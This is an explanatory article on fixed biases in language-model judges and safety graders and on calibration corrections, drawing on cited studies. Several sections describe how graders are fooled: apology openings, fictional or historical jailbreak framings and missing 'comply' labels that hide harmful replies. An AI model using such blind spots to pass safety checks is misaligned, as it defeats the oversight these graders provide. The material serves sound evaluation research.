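# Correcting Fixed Preferences in Language Model Judges and Automated Safety Graders

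## How a grader reaches a verdict, and where fixed preferences enter

A grader is a language model that assigns a verdict to text another model has written. The verdict may be a label such as "unsafe", a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers. Researchers also call a grader a judge or an autograder, and they call one trained specifically to detect harmful content a guard model. AI developers use graders to test whether a new model helps with dangerous requests, and many of the safety figures they publish are counts or averages of grader verdicts.

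A grader's verdict depends partly on fixed preferences that have nothing to do with what the text says. A grader can lean towards "safe" before it reads any text, favour whichever answer comes first, or react to an apology at the start of a reply regardless of what follows. Researchers have devised a range of corrections for these preferences. Any correction changes the scores, but whether it also makes a safety test more accurate depends a good deal on how the preference entered the verdict.

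### Why safety testing relies on graders

People still grade replies by hand for small tests, but this is slow and expensive, as *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out. The volume of testing also keeps growing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes model graders as the default for open-ended answers and cites agreement with human evaluators above 80% for the strongest graders. That still leaves disagreement on up to one verdict in five. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this disagreement is noise or follows a pattern. A consistent preference can shift the result of a comparison between two models, whereas noise mostly makes the comparison less precise.

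Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model, describes about 4,100 simulated sessions for each model under study. A separate judge model, Claude Mythos 5, scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, with 10 as the maximum. Anthropic used averages of those scores to conclude that Mythos 5.1 behaves slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, but it warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and serve mainly to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that graders change over time, so scores on its main measure, the share of responses that OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow, are generally not comparable with those in older cards. Public benchmarks work similarly. In Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, a classifier marks each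 reply safe or unsafe.

### What graders read and return

Guard models have the simplest format. The prompt lists hazard categories, which the user can replace, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories violated. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits Llama Guard, released by Meta in 2023, with establishing this format. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt classification, in which the guard model reads only the user's request, from response classification, in which it also reads the reply. Testing how another model behaves requires response classification.

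Newer guards return more than a safe or unsafe label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with an additional "controversial" class, and *TRACE* (2026) lists guards that add a numerical safety score or a written explanation. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) read whatever policy the user supplies and reason about it before labeling anything.

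The alternative to a guard is a general chat model with grading instructions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) sort these set-ups into four kinds. A pointwise grader scores one answer. A pairwise grader sees two answers and picks the better one. A rubric grader gets a written description of what each score means and chooses among the descriptions. The fourth kind, a variant of the rubric grader, scores several criteria at once and is given only a range for each. Xu and colleagues observe that rubric grading is a multiple-choice question, even though the grader judges only one text, as in pointwise grading. The score descriptions appear in a list, and a grader can favour a particular position in it.

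### From label words to a verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a higher logit means a more probable token. To read a verdict, one stops at the point where the label belongs and looks only at the logits of the label words. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula, which for two labels is

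p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z stands for a logit. Suppose the logit is 11 for "unsafe" and 12 for "safe". Then p(unsafe) is 0.27 and the verdict is "safe". Only the difference between the logits matters. That difference, here −1, is the log-odds of "unsafe": the natural logarithm of p(unsafe) divided by p(safe). Above zero the verdict is "unsafe", below zero "safe".

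Scoring works the same way, with more label words. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gives each one, so a grader that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 4 returns 3.5.

Liu and colleagues note that corrections that work on logits cannot be used with closed models that do not expose them. When a grader reasons before it answers, the label probabilities depend on that reasoning, so a single measurement gives the probabilities for only one line of reasoning.

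### The offset model

The simplest way to represent a fixed preference is to split the log-odds in two:

log-odds of "unsafe" = content evidence + offset

A grader's verdict depends on content evidence, which comes from the text and varies between texts, and on an offset that is the same for every text. When the offset favours a label, it is called the grader's label prior.

Suppose the evidence is +0.5, mildly in favour of "unsafe", and the offset is −1.5. The sum is −1.0, which gives a 0.27 probability of "unsafe" and a verdict of "safe". Without the offset, the probability is 0.62 and the verdict is "unsafe". An offset of this size is plausible. It corresponds to a grader that assigns 82% to "safe" when the evidence is zero. When Liu and colleagues gave guard models a single space as the user's message, Llama Guard assigned 75.5% to "safe" and Llama Guard 3 assigned 90.5%.

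The same offset has little effect on a clear case. With evidence of +4, the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.98 to 0.92, so the verdict stands. Only texts with evidence between 0 and +1.5 change verdict. The effect on a model's score therefore depends on how many borderline replies it writes, and some models write many. Anthropic describes replies in which its new model refused the explicit request but then gave related operational detail. For instance, it declined to name an injection dose, then explained how to make an injection safer. If two models face the same grader, the one that writes more of these half-refusals will gain more from an offset towards "safe", so using one grader for every model doesn't fully cancel the offset.

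Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute build a full statistical model on this additive idea. They model the verdict on a hidden scale as the sum of an intercept, a term for who did the grading, and terms for properties of the graded item. For a yes-or-no verdict, the scale is the log-odds. For a score from 1 to 10, nine thresholds divide the scale, and the score depends on where the sum falls among them. If a human and an automated grader mark the same answers, the grader term measures how far apart their marks are on the hidden scale.

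In the two-part formula, adding 1 to the content evidence of every text and subtracting 1 from the offset leaves every verdict unchanged, so we cannot determine the offset from verdicts alone. We also need a reference point, which is a text or set of texts for which we already know what the evidence should be. A blank-input correction uses a text with no content, a batch correction uses the average over many unlabelled texts, and a third option is to use human labels. Each choice relies on an assumption that may be false.

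With more than two options, each has its own offset. Asato and colleagues estimate a constant for every score from the numbers a model produces when told to pick one at random, and add it to that score's logit. They found that the preferred numbers vary with the model, the task and the range of the scale. Offsets can also depend on an option's position. In a pairwise comparison, the log-odds that the first answer wins are the difference in quality plus a constant for coming first. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the difference but does not change the constant, so averaging over both orders can cancel the constant. Xu and colleagues also found position preferences in rubric lists, with some graders favouring the first option and others the last, depending on the model.

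### Reactions to form

Other fixed preferences are not constant across texts. UK AISI lists preferences for longer outputs, for particular styles and for certain keywords. These are reactions to surface features, properties of a text's form that can vary while its safety stays the same. They need another term:

log-odds of "unsafe" = content evidence + offset + weight × feature

Here the weight is fixed, and the feature varies from reply to reply. The feature could be the reply's length, or a value that is 1 if the reply opens with an apology and 0 if it does not. Dubois and colleagues handle length this way, adding it as a predictor alongside the grader term.

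Suppose two replies contain the same harmful instructions, each with evidence of +1.2, and the grader has no offset but gives an opening apology a weight of −2. The reply without an apology gets a probability of 0.77 and counts as unsafe, while the one that opens with an apology gets 0.31 and passes. A model that has learned to apologise before complying will therefore look safer than one that has not.

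The correction has to depend on whether a reply has the feature, because adding the same constant to every verdict can fix only the average. If half of all replies open with an apology, the average shift is −1. Adding 1 to every verdict corrects that average but leaves verdicts on the apologetic replies 1 too low and verdicts on the plain ones 1 too high.

Form and content are correlated. Most replies that open with an apology are refusals, and a long answer to a dangerous question has more room for dangerous detail, so a grader that uses these cues will often be right. Its reaction to a cue is a bias only to the extent that it persists when the meaning stays fixed, which is harder to measure than a raw correlation between length and verdict.

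### Counting a grader's errors

Safety reports usually publish rates rather than single verdicts. The most common is the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial requests for which the grader judged that the tested model gave harmful help. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge behind such a rate as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 or 0. They also define an "oracle" function that returns 1 exactly when the response is of the undesirable kind. Evaluators usually can't consult the oracle, though an expert's ruling under a written policy comes close. The paper argues that conclusions about safety concern the oracle's verdicts, and that the grader is only a stand-in for the oracle. An evaluation is valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

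The table shows a made-up test of 1,000 replies.

| | Grader: harmful | Grader: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly harmless | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the true share of harmful replies, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The true positive rate (also called recall) is the share of harmful replies the grader flags, 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, 160 of 240, or 67%. The attack success rate based on the grader's flags is 240 in 1,000, or 24%, four points above the true share.

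Suppose an offset pushes this grader a little towards "safe". Both the true and the false positive rate fall, because the offset shifts verdicts on harmful and harmless texts alike. If the grader now catches 140 harmful replies and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is exactly 20%, which is the true rate. But the grader still gets 120 replies wrong, and it now misses 60 harmful ones instead of 40.

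Real graders differ by far more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Three prompted chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. Dividing recall by precision gives the reported attack success rate as a multiple of the true rate. The classifier would overstate the true rate by about a sixth, and the chat model with the lowest recall would report less than a tenth of it.

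Published error rates need checking because papers use different denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a grader with human experts on 270 replies and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. It divides the 10 false positives and the 26 false negatives by all 270 replies. The paper's precision of 94.4% implies that roughly 195 replies were harmful and 75 were harmless. Under the definitions above, the false positive and false negative rates are therefore both about 13%.

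### Three meanings of "calibration"

The literature uses one word, calibration, for three different operations, and a paper's title often doesn't reveal which it means.

Blank-input correction and batch correction, usually called contextual calibration and batch calibration, aim to remove the grader's prior, which is the offset. In the worked example, removing the offset moves the log-odds from −1.0 to +0.5 and changes the verdict.

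Confidence calibration makes a grader's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine guard models and found most of them overconfident; the lowest average error on user prompts was 14.4%. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number, which can never flip a two-way verdict. Dividing by 2, for example, turns log-odds of −1.0 into −0.5 and a probability of 0.27 into 0.38, so the verdict remains "safe". Good confidence calibration is not enough to make a grader useful. A grader that answered "safe" with 80% confidence to every reply in the table would have an expected calibration error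 of zero, but it would also report an attack success rate of zero. Liu and colleagues test contextual calibration as a remedy for poor confidence, but they acknowledge that it was designed for a different purpose.

Correcting a rate with human labels changes the overall figure but not the individual verdicts. People label a sample, estimate the grader's errors from it, and recompute the published rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) does a simple version of this by multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision, which makes several attack methods look much weaker than reported. In the table, this would lower the rate from 24% to 16%. That is below the true rate of 20%, because multiplying by precision removes the 80 false alarms but does not add back the 40 harmful replies the grader missed.

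## Preferences for particular verdict labels

A label prior can come from the label word itself, from the worked examples in the grader's prompt, or from a rubric class that the grader rarely uses. The fix depends on the source, because renaming a label doesn't correct unbalanced examples, and the grader may still neglect a class after the examples are balanced.

### The label word

Language models learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text, so they tend to give common words a higher probability than rare ones, and this carries over into the verdict when the labels are words. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 topics that were equally common in the test set. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to choose a label word more often the more frequent that word was in general text (r = 0.67). Labels with more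 tokens also tend to get a lower probability, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is below 1. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by normalising each label's probability by its length.

Numerical scores are labels too, and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect by keeping a rubric's descriptions but reversing its numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. Each grader also ran twice on the normal scale to measure how often it repeated its own score. Gemma-4-31B gave 97.7% of article summaries the same score on a repeat run, but only 80.8% after the reversal (with the scores converted back). Across seven graders and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement by more than two points beyond repeat noise in 30 of 35 grader-benchmark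 pairs. Some of this may come from a learned habit of treating higher numbers as better, which isn't quite the same as preferring a particular digit.

A preference for "yes" or "no" is harder to study, because changing the word usually changes the verdict too. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in several phrasings, such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The evidence is good for the plain questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the negative answer 479 times out of 3,394 when choosing between two named options, compared with 1,391 times when the negative answer was "no".

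The results from the "disagree" questions are less convincing. On these questions, "no" means that the clause is valid. Llama-3.1-8B had given the positive answer 2,915 times when choosing between named options, so if it were consistent it would have answered "no" 2,915 times here. It did so only 1,390 times. Braun finds an increase because the paper compares this figure with the model's 479 negative answers. Measured against their positive answers, all five models answered "no" too rarely on these questions. The results fit a preference for the negative verdict better than a preference for the word "no".

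Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a test that separates the two. Huang gave ten frontier models moral dilemmas and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half the questions and "no" first in the other half. Huang then repeated the questions with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for which verdict, and measured each preference on a scale from −1 to +1.

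With reasoning turned off for both models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the usual comparison of opposite questions, an extreme lean towards "no", while GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased at −0.08. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of Claude's score and its position for −0.21, and a separate estimate of Claude's preference for the verdict was close to zero. With neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, and other sets of labels gave similar results. Neutral labels would therefore remove most of Claude's preference but not GPT-5.6-Luna's. These figures come from moral questions and may not hold for grading, but the same design would work for a grader.

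### The balance of examples in the prompt

Evaluators often put a few worked examples in a grader's prompt, each with its correct verdict. Zhao and colleagues first reported that a model tends to choose the label that appears most often in these examples. They also found that later examples have more influence. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

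Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of labels affects a grader. They used Llama-3.1-8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos by comparing each one with a reference answer. The verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher logit. The prompt held four examples, and the researchers used four different sets of them. With each set, the model graded the same 400 answers, 200 from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

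| Examples (Yes:No) | NExT-QA: accepted | False accepts / rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted | False accepts / rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2:2, set one | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2:2, set two | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3:1 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

With three Yes examples to one No, the grader's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. Reversing the ratio produced no matching drop in acceptance. On NExT-QA, the Yes-heavy set led to 66 false accepts and only 7 false rejects. Counting only total errors would miss this bias, because the Yes-heavy set led to 73 errors and one of the balanced sets led to 82.

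The errors seem to come from an offset. On NExT-QA, the counts imply that the grader accepted about 65% of good answers and 42% of bad ones with balanced examples, and 94% and 76% with the Yes-heavy set. If the grader had improved at its task, it would have accepted fewer bad answers.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the examples pushed only one way because the grader already leaned towards "Yes", so that No-heavy examples merely cancelled the lean. Their table gives this little support, because with balanced examples the grader's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human one, sometimes above and sometimes below. Alternatively, many of the rejected answers may have been close calls while few of the accepted ones were, so the same push would change many more verdicts in one direction than in the other. The gap between the two logits for each answer would help distinguish these explanations,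 but the researchers didn't record it.

The larger weakness is that the jump appeared with only one set of examples, which also had more questions about the order of events and fewer about causes. According to the paper, accuracy differs by only about nine points between question types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. But that figure is for the questions being graded, while the confound is in the questions used as examples. In a second check with one example instead of four, sets with a Yes example scored 5.1 points higher than sets with a No example on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA. These differences are in the same direction as the jump, but the example was also in the video model's prompt, so it may have changed the answers being graded.

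Earlier work gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the balance of labels among eight examples on 197 two-label tasks, using models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the balance made little difference until more than three quarters of the examples shared a label, and the Yes-heavy set is exactly three quarters Yes. They also found that label bias varied considerably between different sets of examples for the same task, so the Yes-heavy set's effect may partly come from the particular examples in it. Model size probably matters too. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the majority label in four-example prompts, so an 8-billion-parameter grader may be more susceptible than a frontier model.

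Developers can balance the examples before settling these questions, and doing so takes almost no effort. Ahmad and colleagues recommend it, along with averaging over several sets of examples and correcting the label prior directly, but they did not try any correction on the skewed grader. Balanced examples also didn't make the grader agree well with people. Its Cohen's kappa with them (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across the whole study, compared with 0.69 between the two human annotators.

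The experiment used videos, so it is not direct evidence about safety graders. If safety graders react the same way, a prompt whose examples are mostly "safe" will lower the measured rate of harm. Prompt wording can change that rate by a similar amount. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured rate of harmful replies shifted by up to 24.2 points. But a change of wording can also alter what the grader counts as harmful, so a label prior may account for only part of that shift.

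### A rubric class that the grader seldom uses

A grader with more than two classes to choose from may almost never assign one of them. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found this in tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine published kinds of jailbreak and collected the 900 replies from each of two models. Eight graders from five organisations labelled the same replies with the same rubric. Its classes were "refuse", "evasive" (no refusal, but no usable harmful detail either), "comply" and "gibberish". The attack success rate is the share of replies labelled "comply".

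The reference was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a majority vote over three runs. These are the counts for the replies of one of the tested models, Gemma 3 12B:

| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 | 87.0% |
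| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 | 84.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B never used the label "comply", so it reported an attack success rate of zero. Claude Opus 5 measured a rate of 19.9% on the same replies. Of the 128 replies that the reference called compliant, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. Yet it agreed with the reference on 78% of all replies, which many people would take as a sign of a decent grader.

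Agreement is high because most of the replies are refusals. A grader that labelled all 900 replies "refuse" would agree with the reference on 71.6% of them. A grader that missed every compliant reply but labelled all the others correctly would reach 86%. Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 5 have nearly the same agreement, even though one found 51 compliant replies and the other 179.

Graders that choose between two labels can also favour one of them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report graders that recognise more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of outputs are valid, a grader that recognises 96% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones is right about 89% of the time, even though it passes three quarters of the invalid outputs. Comparing how often graders and people use each label reveals this preference. On one benchmark in *CalibratedRubric*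 (2026), graders gave the positive label to between 55.6% and 62.9% of items, while people gave it to 47.1%.

The human labels suggest that the reference gave the "comply" verdict too rarely. Volunteers read a sample of the Gemma 3 replies and judged whether the person had received what they asked for. Weighted to the full set, their answers put compliance at 28.2%, about twice the reference's figure for the same sample. The sample was small (the 95% interval runs from 19% to 41%), but even the low end is far from zero.

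Random variation did not explain the missing class. When Bin Safi sampled the three small graders (8 and 9 billion parameters) three times and took a majority vote, none of their "comply" counts changed by more than three. The pattern also appeared with new requests, with a third tested model, and in a small Mistral grader. For the Gemma 3 replies, the highest attack success rate was 2.7 times the lowest without the three small graders, and 22 times the lowest nonzero rate with them.

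### Counting verdicts per class

As a remedy, Bin Safi proposes printing the number of verdicts in each class. Even with a single grader, a count of 180 "evasive" labels and no "comply" labels is a reason for a person to read some of the "evasive" replies. When several graders have labelled the same replies, a simple rule based on the counts flags any grader that uses a class at most a third as often as a comparison grader does, provided that the comparison grader gives that class to at least 10% of the replies.

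A grader that overuses a label is a poor standard for judging the others. In the other set of replies, one 7-billion-parameter model labelled 435 of 900 replies "comply". Compared with that model, Llama-3.3-70B would have appeared to underuse the label, with 110. Bin Safi therefore excludes any grader that agrees with the reference less often than always giving the same label would, and compares against the second-highest count among the rest. In the table above, the second-highest "comply" count is 164, which puts the limit at about 55. The rule flags the three small graders but not Llama-3.3-70B, which used the label 67 times.

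The check needs no human labels, but it needs at least one grader that uses the class properly. If all the graders avoid the class, their counts will look consistent. The rule also stops working where compliance is rare. For replies from Phi-4-mini, only the 7-billion-parameter model that overuses the class gave "comply" more than 77 times in 900, so the rule gave no result, even though Llama-3.1-8B gave that label to only 2 of the 41 replies the reference marked as compliant. A low count shows only that a class is missing, so people still have to read the replies to find out which labels its members received instead.

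### A label prior or a reaction to framing?

Guard models can be biased towards "safe" even on a blank input, and a similar bias against "comply" would produce the missing class. Bin Safi favours an explanation based on the style of the replies. Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or present it as a question about the past, and the replies take on that style. The rubric describes evasive replies as deflecting into fiction, role-play, general overviews or disclaimers. A grader that relied on style would therefore choose "evasive" even when the story contained the harmful detail. The prompt tells graders to judge substance rather than form, but the small ones may not manage it.

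Breaking the results down by kind of jailbreak lets us compare the two explanations. This table combines both sets of replies and shows how many of the replies labelled compliant in the reference were also labelled "comply" by each grader. The last row covers prompts that put sample exchanges before the request, without a story or historical setting.

| Framing | Reference | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-20b |
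|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 108 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 73 | 107 |
| Fictional | 41 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Sample exchanges | 30 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

Framing seems to matter a lot for the graders Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Qwen3-8B kept 70% of the compliant replies to sample exchanges, 37% of the historical ones and 5% of the fictional ones. A constant offset alone wouldn't produce such differences. Gemma-2-9B shows the same tendency at a lower level.

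Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, kept none of the 30 replies to sample exchanges and only 8 of the 280 compliant replies across all framings. There is no sign that the fictional or historical framing was the main problem. Either a strong prior against the label "comply" or an unusually strict standard for what counts as actionable detail would explain the result.

The breakdown isn't conclusive even for Qwen3-8B, because the framings may differ in content as well as style. Harmful detail may be vaguer in a story than in a direct answer. If so, the fictional replies contain weaker evidence, and a constant offset would remove more of them. Llama-3.3-70B also kept only 2 of the 41, although gpt-oss-20b kept 37.

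A grader can also overuse a class without any preference for its label. Four of the five graders that Asato and colleagues tested gave most replies a helpfulness score of 3 out of 4, although human raters gave 4 most often. The models showed little preference for 3 when they picked numbers at random, so a preference for the digit doesn't explain why they overused that score.

Separating the explanations would require two tests that Bin Safi did not run. The first would keep the class definitions but replace the class names with neutral codes and vary the order of the rubric options, since order can also shift verdicts. If Llama-3.1-8B then began to use the class, the cause of its earlier avoidance would be the old name or the class's place in the list. The second would grade the same harmful content written as a plain answer and as a story. If the verdict changed, the cause would be the framing.

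If a judge's bias is purely a label prior, adding a constant to the logit for "comply" is the right correction. For Qwen3-8B, however, a constant large enough to correct the verdicts on the fictional replies might also make the judge label many plain, harmless overviews as successful attacks.

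## Estimating the label prior from blank inputs or from a batch

Four methods from 2021 to 2023 estimate, without human labels, the constant to add to a logit. Each one measures the model's label probabilities on a blank input, a stub of the prompt, or a string of random words, or averages them over the real texts. It then divides the probabilities for each real text by the result. Researchers designed these methods for language models that classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions, but a grader that returns a single label word does much the same job.

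### A blank in place of the text

In the blank-input correction, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, the evaluator leaves the instructions and worked examples in the prompt and replaces only the text to be graded with a string such as "N/A". For a real text x, the corrected score is

score(label) = p(label | x) / p(label | blank)

The label with the highest score becomes the verdict. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns them back into probabilities.

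The blank-input method assumes that a text with no content should get equal probabilities for all labels, and it treats any departure from equality as the label prior. With one negative and one positive review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Zhao and colleagues compare the procedure to zeroing a weighing scale. The worked examples stay in the prompt during the blank run, so the result also includes any offset they cause. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of correction for graders with unbalanced examples. Each prompt needs its own blank run for the same reason.

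How much the correction helps depends on the choice of blank. On one sentiment test, GPT-3's accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with random keystrokes. Zhao and colleagues chose to average three blanks ("N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word), which gave 79.0%.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies the method with one blank input for each order in which the prompt lists the labels. It raises any label probability from these inputs that is below 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero.

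### Competing wordings

A language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, so a correct answer can lose probability to its synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't listed. A grader could have the same problem if "unsafe" loses probability to "harmful" and "dangerous" while "safe" has fewer alternatives.

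Their remedy is a score called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(label) = log [ p(label | x) / p(label | stub) ]

The stub is a short generic piece of the prompt, usually its ending, such as "because" in "The bar closed because". The score measures how much more likely an answer becomes once the model has the full question. Computing it requires only a prompt template and two log-probabilities per answer, and it works even when each question has its own set of answers.

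For a fixed pair of labels, correcting with a prompt stub uses the same arithmetic as the blank-input correction. The two methods differ in how much of the prompt the reference keeps. If a grader's stub is just "Verdict:", it can't be used to detect an offset that comes from the instructions or the worked examples.

With the largest GPT-3, the PMI score raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. On a two-label sentiment task, the PMI score reached 71.4%, compared with 75.8% for the blank-input correction.

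If the rival wordings are known, adding up their probabilities is more direct. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) do this in *RBCorr* for answer words with and without a leading space. It also helps to check how the model splits each label into tokens because, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* points out, a single token can't distinguish labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate".

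### Random words from the same domain

Words that are typical of a topic can pull a model towards a label, and a blank input contains none of them. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, using a set of tweets that were about half hateful and half neutral. GPT-J had no preference between the labels "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but it assigned 95% to "hate" when given random words from the tweets.

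Their method therefore builds its reference from the vocabulary of the texts:

1. Pool all the words in the unlabelled texts.
2. Draw words at random until the string is as long as an average text.
3. Put the string in the prompt in place of a text and record the label probabilities.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.

The average over the 20 random texts, p̄(label) = (1/20) Σ p(label | random textⱼ), then replaces the probabilities from the blank input. About 50 unlabelled texts provided enough words for the random texts.

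The effect of topic words was largest on tasks that involve detecting something, such as hate speech, irony or, in safety grading, unsafe content. On three tweet datasets for detection tasks, GPT-J's macro-F1 (a score that combines precision and recall for each class, then averages across classes) was 50.8 without a correction, 48.4 with a blank and 64.2 with random words. The blank also lowered the score, and random words raised it, for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that was given task instructions. It scored 64.1 without a correction, 56.7 with a blank and 68.1 with random words.

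Fei and colleagues consider the random strings nearly free of content because they have no grammar and can mix words from all classes. This argument is less convincing for safety grading, because a shuffled list of reagents and temperatures still looks like part of a synthesis recipe. If most of the replies in a test are harmful, their vocabulary will push the estimated label prior towards "unsafe", and the correction will remove that shift as if it were bias, making the grader more lenient.

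### The average over a batch

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, drop the artificial input altogether. They run the model on M real, unlabelled texts and average the probabilities it gives to each label:

p̄(label) = (1/M) Σ p(label | xᵢ)

score(label) = p(label | x) / p̄(label)

The batch correction takes no extra model runs, since the texts need grading anyway. The average can be updated as new batches arrive, and about 10 texts were enough for a good estimate. Across 13 tasks, the smaller of two PaLM 2 models averaged 66.2% accuracy uncorrected, 62.4% when corrected with a blank input, 65.0% with random words and 74.4% with the batch. The larger model averaged 75.2%, 77.8%, 76.9% and 81.1%, in the same order.

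The method assumes that an unbiased model would give each label the same average probability over the batch. That is reasonable if harmful and harmless texts are about equally common. If only 5% of replies are harmful, a low average for "unsafe" is mostly correct, but the method will remove it anyway. Prevalence therefore matters a great deal when researchers apply the correction to safety classifiers.

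Human labels can reduce this problem. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the correction by a strength, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and used labelled texts to choose the best value. This raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. Bhatt and Ivanova instead estimate the average from about 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers from each class. The sample is therefore balanced, as the method assumes, but evaluators must find enough harmful examples to fill half of it.

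### How the threshold moves

With two labels, all of these corrections amount to moving the threshold. Let p be the grader's probability of "unsafe" for a text and b the probability of "unsafe" for the reference. After the division, "unsafe" wins if

p / b > (1 − p) / (1 − b)

Multiplying both sides by b(1 − b) gives p − pb > b − pb, which simplifies to p > b. The correction therefore changes the threshold for flagging a text from 0.5 to b. For a blank-input correction, b is the blank's probability of "unsafe"; for a batch correction, it is the average probability of "unsafe" across the batch.

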